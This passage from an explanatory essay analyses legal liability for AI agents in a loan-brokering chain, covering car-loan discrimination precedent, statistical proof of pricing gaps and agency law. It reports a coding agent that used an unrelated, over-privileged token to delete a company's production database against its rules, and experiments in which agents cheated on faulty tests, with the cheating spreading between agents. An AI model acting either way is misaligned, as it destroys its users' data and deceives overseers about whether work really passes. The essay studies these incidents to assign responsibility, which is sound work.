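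Lenders soon used the decision against borrowers. In 2013 the federal appeals court that covers Tennessee, where Coleman had sued, refused to let Countrywide's mortgage borrowers sue as a class. Countrywide had let loan officers and brokers depart from a standard rate, much as GMAC had let dealers add to the buy rate. The same year, another appeals court upheld a judge's refusal to approve a class settlement with National City Bank that both sides wanted. Coleman's national class would face the same objection today.

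*Dukes* limits who may sue together and leaves open whether the company is liable. A regulator does not need to form a class, so the Bureau could still pursue Ally two years later. The decision matters much more for private borrowers, because few would go to court alone over $162. The credit statute gives them a stronger reason to sue by allowing up to $10,000 in punitive damages in an individual case, plus legal fees, but a borrower must first discover that other people paid less.

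### What survives of the case against the lender

A successful claim against a lender needed a legal wrong and a reason to hold the lender responsible for it. The 2026 rule removed one way of proving the wrong, but the Bureau did not change the definition of a creditor or the notice clause. A lender may therefore still be held responsible for its own policy or for a dealer's violation that it had reason to know about.

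The car-loan cases still support the argument that a company may have to answer for an intermediary's discretion if it designed that discretion, paid for its use and profited from the results. But the plaintiffs and regulators in those cases nearly always also relied on effects to prove discrimination. Without proof by effects, letting a broker choose the markup is not in itself discrimination under the Bureau's reading. A borrower would have to show some other wrong, such as intentional discrimination by the broker, and the lender's knowledge of what the broker was doing would then matter far more than it did in the Ally case.

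Many of the harms that AI agents cause can be proved without statistics. When Sebastian Heyneman's agent committed him to a sponsorship against his instructions, for example, the mistake was plain from a single transaction. The 2026 rule does not affect a case like that, so the car-loan cases' reasoning about who is responsible might be more useful outside discrimination law than within it. But a court could easily refuse to extend it that far, because those cases depended on a statute that defines "creditor" broadly, and the general law of contract and negligence has no such definition.

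### How an AI agent differs from a car dealer

No court appears to have applied the car-loan cases to an AI agent, so any close comparison is an inference from how those cases worked. Opponents of the 2026 rule listed indirect car lending and AI-driven credit models among the areas where intent is hardest to prove. The Bureau replied that disparate-impact liability could burden AI developers and users. Gillis has analysed what the car-loan orders imply about lawful reasons for charging people different prices, which is a separate question from who answers for an intermediary.

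In the loan chain, the broker fills the dealer's role. Between the lender and the broker, the precedent applies much as it would if the broker's employees quoted the rates. Applying it between the broker and its AI agent is a bigger step, because it puts the broker in the lender's position and software in the dealer's.

| Feature | Car dealer | Broker's AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Discretion | Chose a markup within the lender's cap | Chooses a markup within limits the broker sets, if it follows them |
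| Pay | Usually kept about 75% of the markup | Earns nothing, and the broker keeps the money |
| View of the pattern | Saw only its own customers, while the lender saw every dealer's loans | The broker can record every conversation, while the lender sees the final rates |
| Can be sued | Yes, as a company and often as a creditor | No, because it is not a legal person |
| Assets | Had its own money and business to lose | None |

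The car-loan cases fit AI agents most closely on discretion. In one respect the case against the broker is stronger than the case against Ally, because the broker could replace bargaining with a fixed markup by changing the agent's instructions or the software around it. When Nissan's lender took away dealers' discretion, the dealers sent their customers elsewhere, which an AI agent cannot do to a broker. The cases offer little guidance if the agent ignores its limits. Trauger rejected GMAC's attempt to blame the dealer partly because the dealer had stayed within GMAC's markup policy. If the broker caps the markup at one percentage point and the agent adds 1.29, the extra 0.29 lies outside the discretion the broker gave it.

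The lessons about pay fit AI agents less well, because a dealer had a personal reason to raise the rate and an agent doesn't benefit from a commission. The broker's interest can still influence the agent through its instructions, much as a request to favour sponsors affected many models' flight recommendations in the experiment by Wu and colleagues. This suggests that Ally's alternative to monitoring, paying dealers in a way that left them no discretion over the rate, should apply to the broker. A broker that earns more from a higher markup has a reason to write instructions that raise rates, or to ignore an agent that raises them unprompted. The lender gains too, and would receive about $20,000 of the $81,000 that group B overpaid if it kept a quarter of the markup, as lenders typically did in Cohen's account.

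The broker's size affects whether the broker or the lender can more easily detect a pattern. A large broker could have better evidence than Ally had, because its records might include the conversation behind each price. But suppose 100 small brokers use similar agents and each serves five of the 500 group B borrowers. No single broker could reliably detect a gap of 0.29 percentage points from so few loans, but the lender could find it by comparing loans across its whole portfolio. In that case, the argument for making the lender check is as strong as it was for Ally.

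The biggest difference between a car dealer and an AI agent is their legal status. When a lender was held liable, the Federal Trade Commission could still pursue the dealer as well. An AI agent cannot pay compensation or obey a court order, so if the broker does not answer for its agent's prices, nobody at that point in the chain does. The broker also cannot use GMAC's defence that another business set the rate. In California, AB 316 prevents the broker from arguing in its defence that the AI acted autonomously.

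But this also means the precedent adds less to a case against the broker than it first seems to. The car-loan cases dealt with one company's responsibility for another's choices. A broker that quotes prices through software might just be setting its own prices, and a court could hold it responsible without any analogy to dealers. The precedent is more useful against the lender, which might otherwise argue that it neither chose the markup nor ran the agent. Borrowers will have a strong practical reason to pursue the lender if the broker can't afford to repay them, but the lender's wealth is not a legal ground for making it pay.

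### Is one AI agent a common policy?

In *Dukes*, the majority found it hard to believe that all of Walmart's managers would use their discretion in the same way "without some common direction". An AI agent that serves every borrower, by contrast, uses the same model and instructions in each conversation. Those instructions are a common direction, so borrowers could argue that they provide the link between claims that was missing in *Dukes*.

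In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California accepted a related argument at an early stage. Job applicants over 40 allege that Workday's screening software discriminated against them because of their age. In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin let them proceed provisionally as a group, treating the use of Workday's AI system to score and rank applicants as a single alleged policy. The decision gives borrowers limited help, because she applied a more lenient test than the one in *Dukes* and did not decide whether the software had discriminated. The case also concerns a tool that screens applications, and a bargaining agent has more opportunity to treat each person differently.

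A broker could use that difference to argue that the reasons for the prices varied from loan to loan, just as they varied between managers at Walmart. One borrower may have paid more because she did not haggle, and another because she asked a lot of questions. Language models can also give different answers to the same request, so two identical borrowers might receive different quotes by chance.

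How well this defence works would depend on what caused the gap. If the broker told the agent to charge for the work each application took, and the agent counted questions as work, all the affected borrowers could ask whether that instruction was lawful, and one answer would apply to them all. If the agent was instead free to bargain and charged more to people who haggled less, the case would look more like *Dukes*, and the borrowers would need evidence that the agent responded to haggling consistently.

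The borrowers must also have dealt with substantially the same agent. If the broker switched to a new model halfway through the year, customers from before and after the change might need separate classes. If thousands of dealers each configured their own agent on one developer's model, the lender's only common policy might again be letting them charge different rates. The strongest common link would then be the model, which the lender did not build.

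A clear common policy would let the borrowers sue together, but they would still have to prove discrimination. If an agent applied one neutral pricing rule to everybody and group B paid more as a result, the rule might be lawful under the Bureau's reading of the credit statute. The broker could even cite the agent's consistency as evidence that it had treated everyone alike. The 500 borrowers would then need a state law that lets them prove discrimination by its effects, or evidence that something other than a neutral rule had raised their rates.

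## Establishing where the harm entered

The 500 group B borrowers know only that they paid 6.29%. Before they can hold anyone responsible, they have to show that the extra 0.29 points was more than chance and find where in the chain it entered. A small overcharge spread over many loans shows up only in statistics. Tracing a single event, such as an agent deleting a company's database, requires a record of who did what.

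### Comparing similar borrowers

To prove a pattern, an analyst starts by comparing borrowers who differ in ethnicity but are alike in everything that ought to affect the price. This is easy in the loan chain, because groups A and B have the same credit risk. With real loans, the analyst has to choose which other differences to adjust for, and the choice can decide the result. Suppose the broker's agent charges for the questions a borrower asks, and group B borrowers ask more. Adjusting for the number of questions would make the price gap disappear, even though the charge for questions caused it.

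Ally offered further factors that might explain the gap, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Department of Justice decided that Ally had not adequately shown that these factors reflected legitimate business needs. Which factors belong in the comparison is therefore partly a legal question that better statistics alone can't answer.

### Estimating race from a name and an address

US lenders must try to record a mortgage borrower's race, but the law forbids them to collect it for car loans. Analysts therefore estimate it, usually by a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). Lanning, in *Testing Models of Economic Discrimination Using the Discretionary Markup*, explains how it works. The method starts with census figures on how people with a given surname describe their race. It then updates those figures using the neighbourhood where the borrower lives:

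P(race | surname, place) = P(race | surname) × P(place | race) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all races)

For example, suppose 60% of people with the borrower's surname are white and 40% are Black. Her neighbourhood is home to 1 in every 100,000 white Americans and 6 in every 100,000 Black Americans. Multiplying each surname percentage by the neighbourhood figure for the same race gives 0.6 for white and 2.4 for Black, so the method gives her an 80% probability of being Black. It assumes that among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where someone lives.

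An analyst can use these probabilities directly in the comparison, as the agencies did with Ally, or can assign each borrower to the most likely group. Assigning people to groups is simpler but mislabels many of them. A borrower with a 25% chance of being Black counts as white, although one in four such borrowers is Black. In Lanning's data, the average gap in markup between Black and white borrowers was 21 basis points when he used the probabilities and 14 when he assigned people to groups.

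Lenders and their allies in Congress attacked the method. *Fair Lending*, which presents key findings from a study by the consultancy Charles River Associates on a lenders' trade association's website, argues that errors in estimating race probably overstated the gaps, and that most of the variation disappears after adjusting for those errors and for business factors. *Unsafe at Any Bureaucracy* (2015), by Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee, cites internal Bureau documents to argue that, among applicants whose race was known, the method could identify only about 19 of every 100 African-Americans.

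That figure matters most when an analyst has to label each person. Probabilities can give a fair estimate of an average gap even if the method can label few individuals with confidence. A stronger objection is that the method counts too many minority borrowers in tests on mortgages, where the true answer is available. Lanning replies that the method is calibrated to the whole population, and that minorities are under-represented among home buyers. In the survey he used, Black people made up 14.1% of respondents, 8.6% of those who had ever bought a home and 12.5% of those who had recently bought a car from a dealership. The overcount should therefore be smaller for car loans. But this reply concerns how many borrowers were affected, and it doesn't fully answer the complaint that the estimated gap is too large.

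Labelling errors can make the gap look smaller or larger. Random errors mix the groups together, which makes a real gap look smaller. But if dealers in mostly Black neighbourhoods charge everyone more, the method exaggerates the effect of race, because it treats their white customers as partly Black based on their addresses. Charles River Associates raises a related problem, that combining many dealers' loans can produce a gap even if no dealer treats its own customers unequally. Cohen and Nissan's expert had disagreed about this, and the answer still depends on whether the lender is responsible for its whole network or only for what happens at each dealer.

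### Why dealers charged Black borrowers more

A gap alone isn't enough to establish its cause. The cause matters more under the Bureau's 2026 rule than it did in the Ally case, because borrowers relying on federal credit law may now have to prove intent. Lanning, an economist who did much of this work while employed at the Bureau, tested four explanations using data on more than 7.5 million car loans made between 2008 and 2013. The average markup was 1.12 percentage points.

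He found little support for the idea that Black customers paid more because they bargained less well. If bargaining skill mattered, customers who got a good price on the car should also have had smaller loan markups. Dealers marked up 74.5% of loans to the customers who got the best prices and 78.6% of loans to those who got the worst, and the average markup was almost the same for both groups.

Lanning found that the gap was narrower in states with more highly prejudiced people. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that prejudiced dealers made shopping around harder for Black customers, who then accepted worse offers elsewhere. If that were the cause, the gap should be wider in those states.

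Dealers might also have charged Black customers more because they assumed those customers knew less about finance. Lanning tested this by checking whether a high credit score changed the gap. He predicts in one passage of his draft that a good score should help Black customers more than white ones, and in another that it should help them less. It helped them slightly more, narrowing the gap by about 4 basis points, and he counted this as evidence against the explanation. It is safer to conclude that credit scores made little difference to the gap.

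The remaining explanation was prejudice. In the economist Gary Becker's model, Black customers avoid the most prejudiced dealers, so the gap depends on the most prejudiced dealers they still deal with and hardly at all on average prejudice. Lanning measured prejudice from a national survey of racial attitudes. Moving from the least to the most prejudiced region on Becker's measure predicted an extra 71 basis points of markup for Black borrowers, compared with only 4 for the same move in average prejudice.

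He concluded that prejudice explains a substantial part of the gap, but his evidence does not fully support that. The survey recorded the views of the general public, not dealers. His measure of prejudice varied only by state, which left him with 51 effective observations, and the link was not statistically significant at conventional levels once he added credit scores. The paper is also a preliminary draft. Even with millions of loans and complete pricing records, he could not establish why individual dealers charged what they did.

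### How many loans it takes to see a gap

Markups vary a lot from loan to loan, so two groups will almost always differ a little by chance. The standard error measures how large such chance differences tend to be:

standard error = s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

Here, s is the standard deviation of the markups, a measure of how much they vary, and n₁ and n₂ are the number of loans in each group. Lanning's loans had a standard deviation of 0.87 points, so one point is a realistic round figure for the loan chain.

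| Loans in each group | Observed gap | Standard error | Plausible range for the true gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.29 points | 0.063 | 0.17 to 0.41 |
| 20 | 0.29 points | 0.32 | −0.33 to 0.91 |

With 500 loans in each group, chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in 200,000 times. With 20 in each group, chance would produce one more than a third of the time, and an analyst could not rule out that group B was being charged less. An analyst needs about 190 loans in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.29 points.

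Few intermediaries make that many loans. In the year the agencies analysed, Ally bought more than 800,000 contracts from over 12,000 dealers, an average of about 67 each. A little over a fifth of the contracts had African-American, Hispanic or Asian borrowers, or perhaps 14 per dealer. Ally's settlement required it to test every dealer each quarter, but the test at an average dealer would have covered only three or four minority borrowers.

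The party that holds the pooled data, which in the loan chain is the lender, may therefore be the only one able to see the harm. The model's developer might serve hundreds of brokers but never learn the final terms of a loan. But the lender cannot tell from a gap across its whole portfolio which broker's agent produced it, or how.

### Testing an agent with changed names

An investigator can test software by submitting the same application under several names. This comes close to sending a dealer the same customer twice with a different skin colour, which Lanning could not do. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to hiring, lending and medical triage. It gives each profile, written without demographic details, six kinds of name: male and female versions of white, Black and Hispanic names. In lending, the model had to approve or refuse a loan and assign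 it to one of five interest-rate tiers.

They ran the test with the model deciding directly, reasoning first, acting out a debate between an advocate and a sceptic, or able to ask for more information. In another condition, they only lengthened the instructions, to check whether length alone made a difference. They collected 7,909 decisions in June and August 2026 from four models: Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Fable, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model.

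They reported lending results for Haiku and Llama, and none of the ten tests found that any group consistently got worse terms. In one Llama test, rates varied between names by more than the model's ordinary noise, but no group consistently got the worst rates. Four hiring tests did find a small, consistent difference. White men's names scored lowest in all four, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100, which is the opposite of what most studies of this kind find.

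The lending result is good evidence against a large bias in these two models but weak evidence against a small one. Most of the Haiku tests had a 92% chance of detecting an effect of 0.8 standard deviations, but only a 48% chance of detecting one of 0.5. In these tests, the standard deviation measures how much the model's answers vary when the same request is repeated. The gap in the loan chain is 0.29 standard deviations, so a test this size could easily miss it if most of the variation in markups came from the agent responding differently to the same request. Haiku also approved 94% of the borderline applications, which left little room for a name to change the decision.

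The project also shows how easily an investigator can find discrimination that isn't there. In an earlier draft, Morla and colleagues compared the spread between the highest and lowest of six groups with the difference between two repeated runs, and reported a substantial disparity of about 2.4 times the noise. But six numbers spread out more by chance than two do. They later proved that, if the noise is normally distributed, the ratio would be about 2.25 even without discrimination.

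Every decision in their tests came from a single request to a model, so none of the tests involved bargaining or a real chain of agents. To learn about its own agent, the broker would have to run the test with that agent's actual instructions and tools. This should be inexpensive, since 1,080 decisions from Haiku cost about $2.20.

A rerun is less useful for proving what happened on one occasion, so someone investigating a single event needs a record made at the time. Morla and colleagues sent a model the same request three times at its most predictable setting and got two different actions. They also could not say exactly which version of the Anthropic models had answered in their August tests, because their software recorded only the product tier.

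### What a record of the chain must contain

To be usable, a record must show who instructed whom, under what authority, and with what data and model versions, and it must link these details across every hand-off. Otherwise it can be misleading, as in the earlier example, where Agent B appeared to be at fault because the log did not show that Agent A had started the task.

Authority needs two entries, one for what the agent's instructions permit and one for what its passwords and access tokens let it do, because the two often differ. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, separates the developer's default settings, the deployer's grant of access and the user's request, any of which may have created the conditions for harm. He also reports a claim by Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, that when AI companies had blamed a system for escaping human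 control, the audit trails later showed it doing what it had been told.

In the loan chain, the same 6.29% could have arisen in five ways, and a different part of the record would reveal each one.

| Possible cause | What the record would need to show |
|---|---|
| The agent asked more of borrowers who haggled less | Every offer and reply in each conversation |
| It counted questions as work | The broker's instruction, and how the agent worked out the charge |
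| It steered trusting borrowers to the dearer offer | The instructions in force that day, and the cheaper offers it did not present |
| It went above the broker's cap | The cap, whether any software enforced it, and the rate quoted |
| It used an unsuitable sub-agent | The hand-off message, the sub-agent's identity and version, and its reply |

The final loan papers contain almost none of this information. The broker and its suppliers hold most of it, so the borrowers may have to sue before they can find out who the right defendant is.

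### Naming the agent and step that failed

Long records are slow to read, so researchers have tried to automate the search for the error. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems. They looked for the decisive error, meaning the earliest step that would have turned failure into success if corrected. Their best method for identifying the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, and their best for identifying the exact step only 14.2%.

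Methods for finding the step that caused a failure improved quickly. Later in 2025, West, Weng and colleagues had a model work out what would have happened if a suspect step had gone differently (*Abduct, Act, Predict*). The method found the right step in 47% of logs from automatically built systems and 29% of logs from hand-built ones. Language models have advanced a great deal since, so these figures are little help in judging what the method can do now.

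A more lasting difficulty is the assumption that there is one decisive error. Lawyers ask a similar question when they test whether harm would have happened "but for" a certain act, and often several acts pass. The loss of a small company's database in April 2026 is an example.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage bookings. On 24 April 2026, the date given by the AI Incident Database, an AI agent was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system kept for testing. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Crane, describes what happened next in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

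The agent tried to fix a problem with login credentials by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. To do so, it searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed deletions. The agent sent a single command, and the live database was gone nine seconds later. Rental companies had no booking records for customers arriving the next morning.

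Abdelwahab gives Railway's version in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Both writers had an interest in the story, since Crane wrote while his data was still missing and Abdelwahab works for Railway. They agree on what the command was, that the token could authorise it and that there was no confirmation step, so these are the firmest facts.

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about the token and the backups. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full power over an account. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but he conceded that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest route gave too much access. Crane believed the deletion had also destroyed the recent backups, leaving him with a three-month-old one. According to Abdelwahab, the backups only looked unavailable, and Railway also kept separate copies for disasters.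 Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reported that Railway recovered the data within days, apparently in full, which favours Railway's account of the backups.

Crane relied heavily on what he called the agent's confession. Asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and it listed the rules it had broken. This is weak evidence of the cause, because the model wrote it afterwards in reply to an accusing question. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, cites research showing that a model's written reasoning can leave out what drove its behaviour. The command, which both sides reproduce, is much better evidence.

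| Party | What it contributed |
|---|---|
| PocketOS | Left a powerful token where the agent could read it, and had no recent backup that it could restore itself |
| Cursor | Supplied the agent, whose written rules against destructive commands did not stop this one |
| Anthropic | Supplied the model, which produced the command despite those rules |
| Railway | Made it easy to create a token with too much access, and let a command sent by software delete data at once |

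The table is probably least complete for Cursor and Anthropic, since Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either when the data was restored. Railway's part is better documented. Railway gave people 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through its website, but no such period for deletions made through its programming interface. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee explained this difference to another customer who had lost a volume on 13 April. The interface's documentation also described the deletion as permanent, so Railway very likely knew of the risk before PocketOS lost its data.

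A narrower token or a confirmation step would probably have prevented the loss. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions by software, so the same command would now do little lasting damage. Yet a tool that searched the agent's log for one decisive error would probably flag the deletion and miss the token and Railway's design. Even a complete list of causes does not show how much weight each should have in dividing the loss.

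### When misconduct spreads between agents

The PocketOS case involved one agent and one command. Tracing a cause is harder when many agents read each other's work, as Vaid's experiments show. In 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents, he gave the agents programming problems that included a faulty test. An agent could pass the test only by writing code that cheated, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could fail the test or report it.

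When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could open a shared file showing its teammates' earlier code and whether the system had accepted it. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats helped, but did not always stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them went on to cheat.

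Vaid also connected agents in networks of 256, where each could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the next round to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

An investigator who finds the first cheat may still need to look further back, because cheating can begin without an example to follow. In the team experiment, a third of agents cheated in the first round, when the shared file was still empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the agents' instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Whoever wrote that sentence contributed to the cheating without asking for it. Of 68 agents working alone with the sentence, 30 cheated, while 4 of 68 team agents did so without it.

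The "but for" test also fails. With one OpenAI model, 44% of agents cheated when they saw no accepted cheats, 96% when they saw one and 100% when they saw three. An agent that saw three would probably still have cheated if any one of them had been removed. Each teammate could therefore truthfully deny that its own example made the difference, although together the examples made cheating close to certain. Looking for copied text helps little either, because in the experiment where Vaid checked, every agent that cheated had written its own code.

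The choice of model also mattered. Claude Opus 5.5 followed the rule every time, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Warnings from honest agents cut cheating in the networks from 30% to 12%. So the company that chose the model, the one that ran the acceptance check and the one that designed the shared file could all have reduced the harm, even if none of them caused the first cheat.

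These experiments covered only programming, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. The habit also did not carry over to a second problem, on which all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule. Nobody has shown that overcharging spreads between loan agents in the same way. Madigan and colleagues, whom Morla and colleagues cite, found a hint of a related problem when they simulated credit scoring by several agents and saw bias that they could not attribute to any single agent.

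Suppose the lender's system accepts one loan at 1.29 points above the buy rate, despite the broker's cap of one point. Suppose also that many brokers' agents can read a shared list of accepted loans. If others start quoting 1.29, identifying the first agent to quote it would explain little about the next hundred loans. An investigator would learn more by asking who ran the list and why the system accepted the loan, and would also need a record of what each agent had read before it set its price.

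## Deciding whether a principal answers for its agent without being at fault

Suppose the broker's records show that its AI agent raised group B's rates, even though the broker had chosen, instructed and checked the agent with reasonable care. The 500 borrowers have still overpaid $81,000. Because the broker was not negligent, they need a ground for suing it that does not depend on its fault. The oldest such ground is vicarious liability, which makes a principal pay for its agent's wrong.

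US judges often start from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the American Law Institute's summary of the case law. It isn't binding, but judges give it a lot of weight. Under its rules, a victim generally has to show that the principal controlled the agent's work and that the agent did something legally wrong within the scope of that work.

### Control, and the exception for independent contractors

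Chang's *Algorithm as Agent* (2026) explains the Restatement's four conditions for an agency relationship: the principal has shown that it wants the agent to act for it, the agent acts on the principal's behalf, the principal has a right to control the agent, and the agent has agreed or started work. The label in the contract does not determine whether an agency relationship exists, so a lender could not avoid answering for its broker just by calling it an independent contractor.

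A right to control an agent is not enough by itself to make someone answer for that agent. In *Meyer v. Holley* (2003), a salesman at Triad, a California property company, allegedly stopped an interracial couple from buying a house because of race. The couple sued Triad and, separately, David Meyer, its president and only shareholder. An appeals court held that Meyer could be liable because he had the right to control the salesman. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. The salesman worked for Triad, so under the ordinary rules Triad would answer for him, not its owner. The Court sent the case back for the lower court to consider whether anything else about Meyer's position made him a principal.

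Employers answer for more than other principals do. Chang notes that, under the Restatement, an agent is an employee if the principal is entitled to decide how it does the job. An independent contractor decides that itself, and its client does not usually pay for its wrongs. Some agents are also independent contractors. For example, a lawyer can commit a client to a settlement, but the client doesn't pay if the lawyer runs someone over on the way to court. The client would still answer for a wrong it had authorised, and often for a false statement that the lawyer appeared to have authority to make.

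A broker that has its own staff and offices and works with several lenders looks like an independent contractor. If a lender supplied the AI agent and wrote its instructions, the broker would look more like an employee. Judge Trauger thought that GMAC's forms, sales training and loans of staff justified a trial on whether the dealer was its agent. That is a much weaker conclusion than a finding that GMAC controlled how the dealer worked.

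A non-delegable duty would make a company liable for a contractor even if the company had taken all reasonable care. In *Meyer*, the Court refused to read such a duty into the Fair Housing Act for a company's owners and officers, because Congress had not created one. That January 2003 decision may be part of the reason Trauger dismissed the claims that year that GMAC was vicariously liable on this basis.

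### A wrong within the scope of the work

Vicarious liability passes an existing liability on to the principal, so the principal is not liable if the agent merely drove a hard but lawful bargain.

The agent must also have been doing its job. Under the Restatement, employees act within the scope of their work when they do what the employer assigned. They step outside it when they do something of their own that serves no purpose of the employer's, such as borrowing the delivery van for a holiday. Disobedience alone doesn't put them outside it, so a driver who speeds against orders while making a delivery is still acting within the scope of the work.

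Courts also consider which mistakes an employer should expect. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper on AI and agency law, gives the example of drunkenness, which may fall within the scope of a sailor's work but not a truck driver's. In the 1968 case behind that example, a Coast Guard sailor returned to his ship drunk and damaged the dry dock by opening valves, and the government had to pay.

### Authority to make a deal

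Whether a contract made by an agent binds its principal depends on the agent's authority. An agent has actual authority if it reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it to act. It has apparent authority if the other side reasonably believes it may act, and that belief comes from the principal's own words or conduct. The agent's assurances about its own powers don't create apparent authority, which matters because language models can invent such assurances.

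Suppose the broker's AI agent offers a borrower 4.5%, below the lender's buy rate, and she accepts. The broker never permitted this, so the agent had no actual authority to offer it. But the broker used the agent to quote rates to customers, and 4.5% is believable. If a court applied the usual rules to software, the broker would probably have to honour the offer and cover the shortfall of about $274 over the loan. A borrower who persuaded the agent to offer 0.5% would have a weaker case, because she should have suspected a mistake.

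Apparent authority is less useful to the group B borrowers. It can bind the broker to a deal, but they already have one and object to its price.

### Who answers for a sub-agent

In law, an agent that appoints a sub-agent is responsible to the principal for what the sub-agent does. The agent needs the principal's permission to make the appointment, though that permission can be implied. If the principal gave permission, the sub-agent's acts count as the principal's in dealings with outsiders. Otherwise, the principal can usually disown the sub-agent, and the agent that appointed it is responsible.

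An AI agent cannot appoint anybody in this sense. If the broker's AI agent passes the pricing to another company's software, a court would have to decide whether the broker agreed to the hand-off. In Srinivasan's example, where the first agent picks the next while running, no person makes that choice. A court might still find that the broker agreed in advance by letting its software choose. Separately, the lender would have a good argument that it had not allowed the broker to pass on the pricing.

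*Agents Aren't Agents* argues that the AI system cannot be a sub-agent either. A sub-agent must be personally liable to the principal, but an AI system has nothing to pay damages with. A sub-agent must also put the principal's interests ahead of the appointing agent's, but an AI system's developer gives it instructions that override the user's. The paper concludes that the company providing the system must be the legal agent and take full responsibility for what the system does.

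### Can an AI system be an agent in law?

The whole scheme is hard to apply to AI agents. An AI agent has no assets, and because it is not a legal person, it cannot agree to act for anyone. It also owes no legal duties, so strictly speaking it cannot commit a wrong for its principal to answer for.

Deborah DeMott, the law professor who drafted the Restatement, thought that software cannot be an agent in law. The Restatement's commentary treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, so an unexpected malfunction has the same legal consequences as it would with any other instrument. This is the orthodox position, and it does not depend on the fiction that software can make promises. However, the commentary dates from 2006 and describes programs "at present".

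It also leaves a gap when software replaces an employee. If a careful broker's human employee misleads a borrower, the broker pays. If software does the same thing, no employee has committed a wrong for which the broker must answer, and the borrower may have to prove that the broker itself was careless. The broker could therefore lower its legal risk by automating the job.

Anat Lior's *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020) proposes treating an AI system as an agent for the purpose of liability only, with the people or companies behind it answering for harm as an employer would. The system would not need legal personality because it would never be the defendant. The proposal is attractive because victims would keep the protection they have against employers.

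*Agents Aren't Agents* objects that the analogy doesn't work for scope of employment. Courts decide what falls within that scope by looking at human failings and private motives, such as drinking or running a personal errand. Software rarely has anything comparable, so the paper considers it more natural to treat everything an AI agent does as within its job. The company would then answer for every malfunction, which is in effect strict liability. This is a good reason to doubt that the old limits would protect companies, but people who favor strict liability can accept that result.

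In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin address the problem that an AI agent, having no intentions, may have committed no wrong for its principal to answer for. They propose judging AI by objective standards of conduct, such as what a reasonable person would have done, and holding the people and companies that design and use it responsible. A company should not owe less care because it has replaced a person with software. If a human loan officer would have broken the law by telling a borrower that no cheaper offer existed, the broker could not defend the same statement from its software by arguing that software has no intentions.

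Their approach suits misleading statements and careless advice. It is harder to apply where a statute requires intent, as the federal credit statute does under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's 2026 reading. If the agent guessed a borrower's ethnicity from her surname and charged her more, a judge could ask whether a person who priced loans that way would have discriminated. But that would attribute to the broker an intention that nobody there had.

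### Treating the output as the company's own act

Courts can avoid the dispute by treating what the software does as the company's own act. Contract law already comes close to this. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, software can form a contract even if no person reviewed the deal.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is the best-known example outside contract law. Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that a passenger could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity.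 The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

In *Moffatt*, the tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The chatbot's words counted as the airline's own, but the airline was also at fault. The decision therefore did not make companies automatically liable for their chatbots, although people often cite it as if it did. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts.

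A regional court in Munich went further on fault. In a judgment dated 28 May 2026, it ordered Google to stop publishing false AI summaries about two publishers (LG München I, 2026). A search for one publisher's name and the German word for "scam" had produced a summary that began with "Yes" and linked the publishers to unrelated companies. The summary's first source was a law firm's article that mentioned neither publisher.

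German law distinguishes between causing an infringement directly and only contributing to it, as Vetrugno explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (2026). Search engines had usually counted as contributors, so they had to act only after someone reported an obvious violation. The Munich court treated Google as a direct infringer because its summaries had their own wording and structure, and some of their claims appeared in none of the linked pages. Google had also introduced the AI, and only Google could influence its algorithms. The court worried that victims would otherwise have nobody to sue, because the websites had never made the false claims.

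The publishers did not have to prove fault because they sought an order to stop, which German law grants without it. Compensation usually requires fault, so the ruling is weaker support for making a careful broker repay $81,000. The publishers had also warned Google twice, and the court left open whether Google would have had to check the summaries without a warning. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, one claim failed because the publishers had not shown that a statement about working with a debt collector was false.

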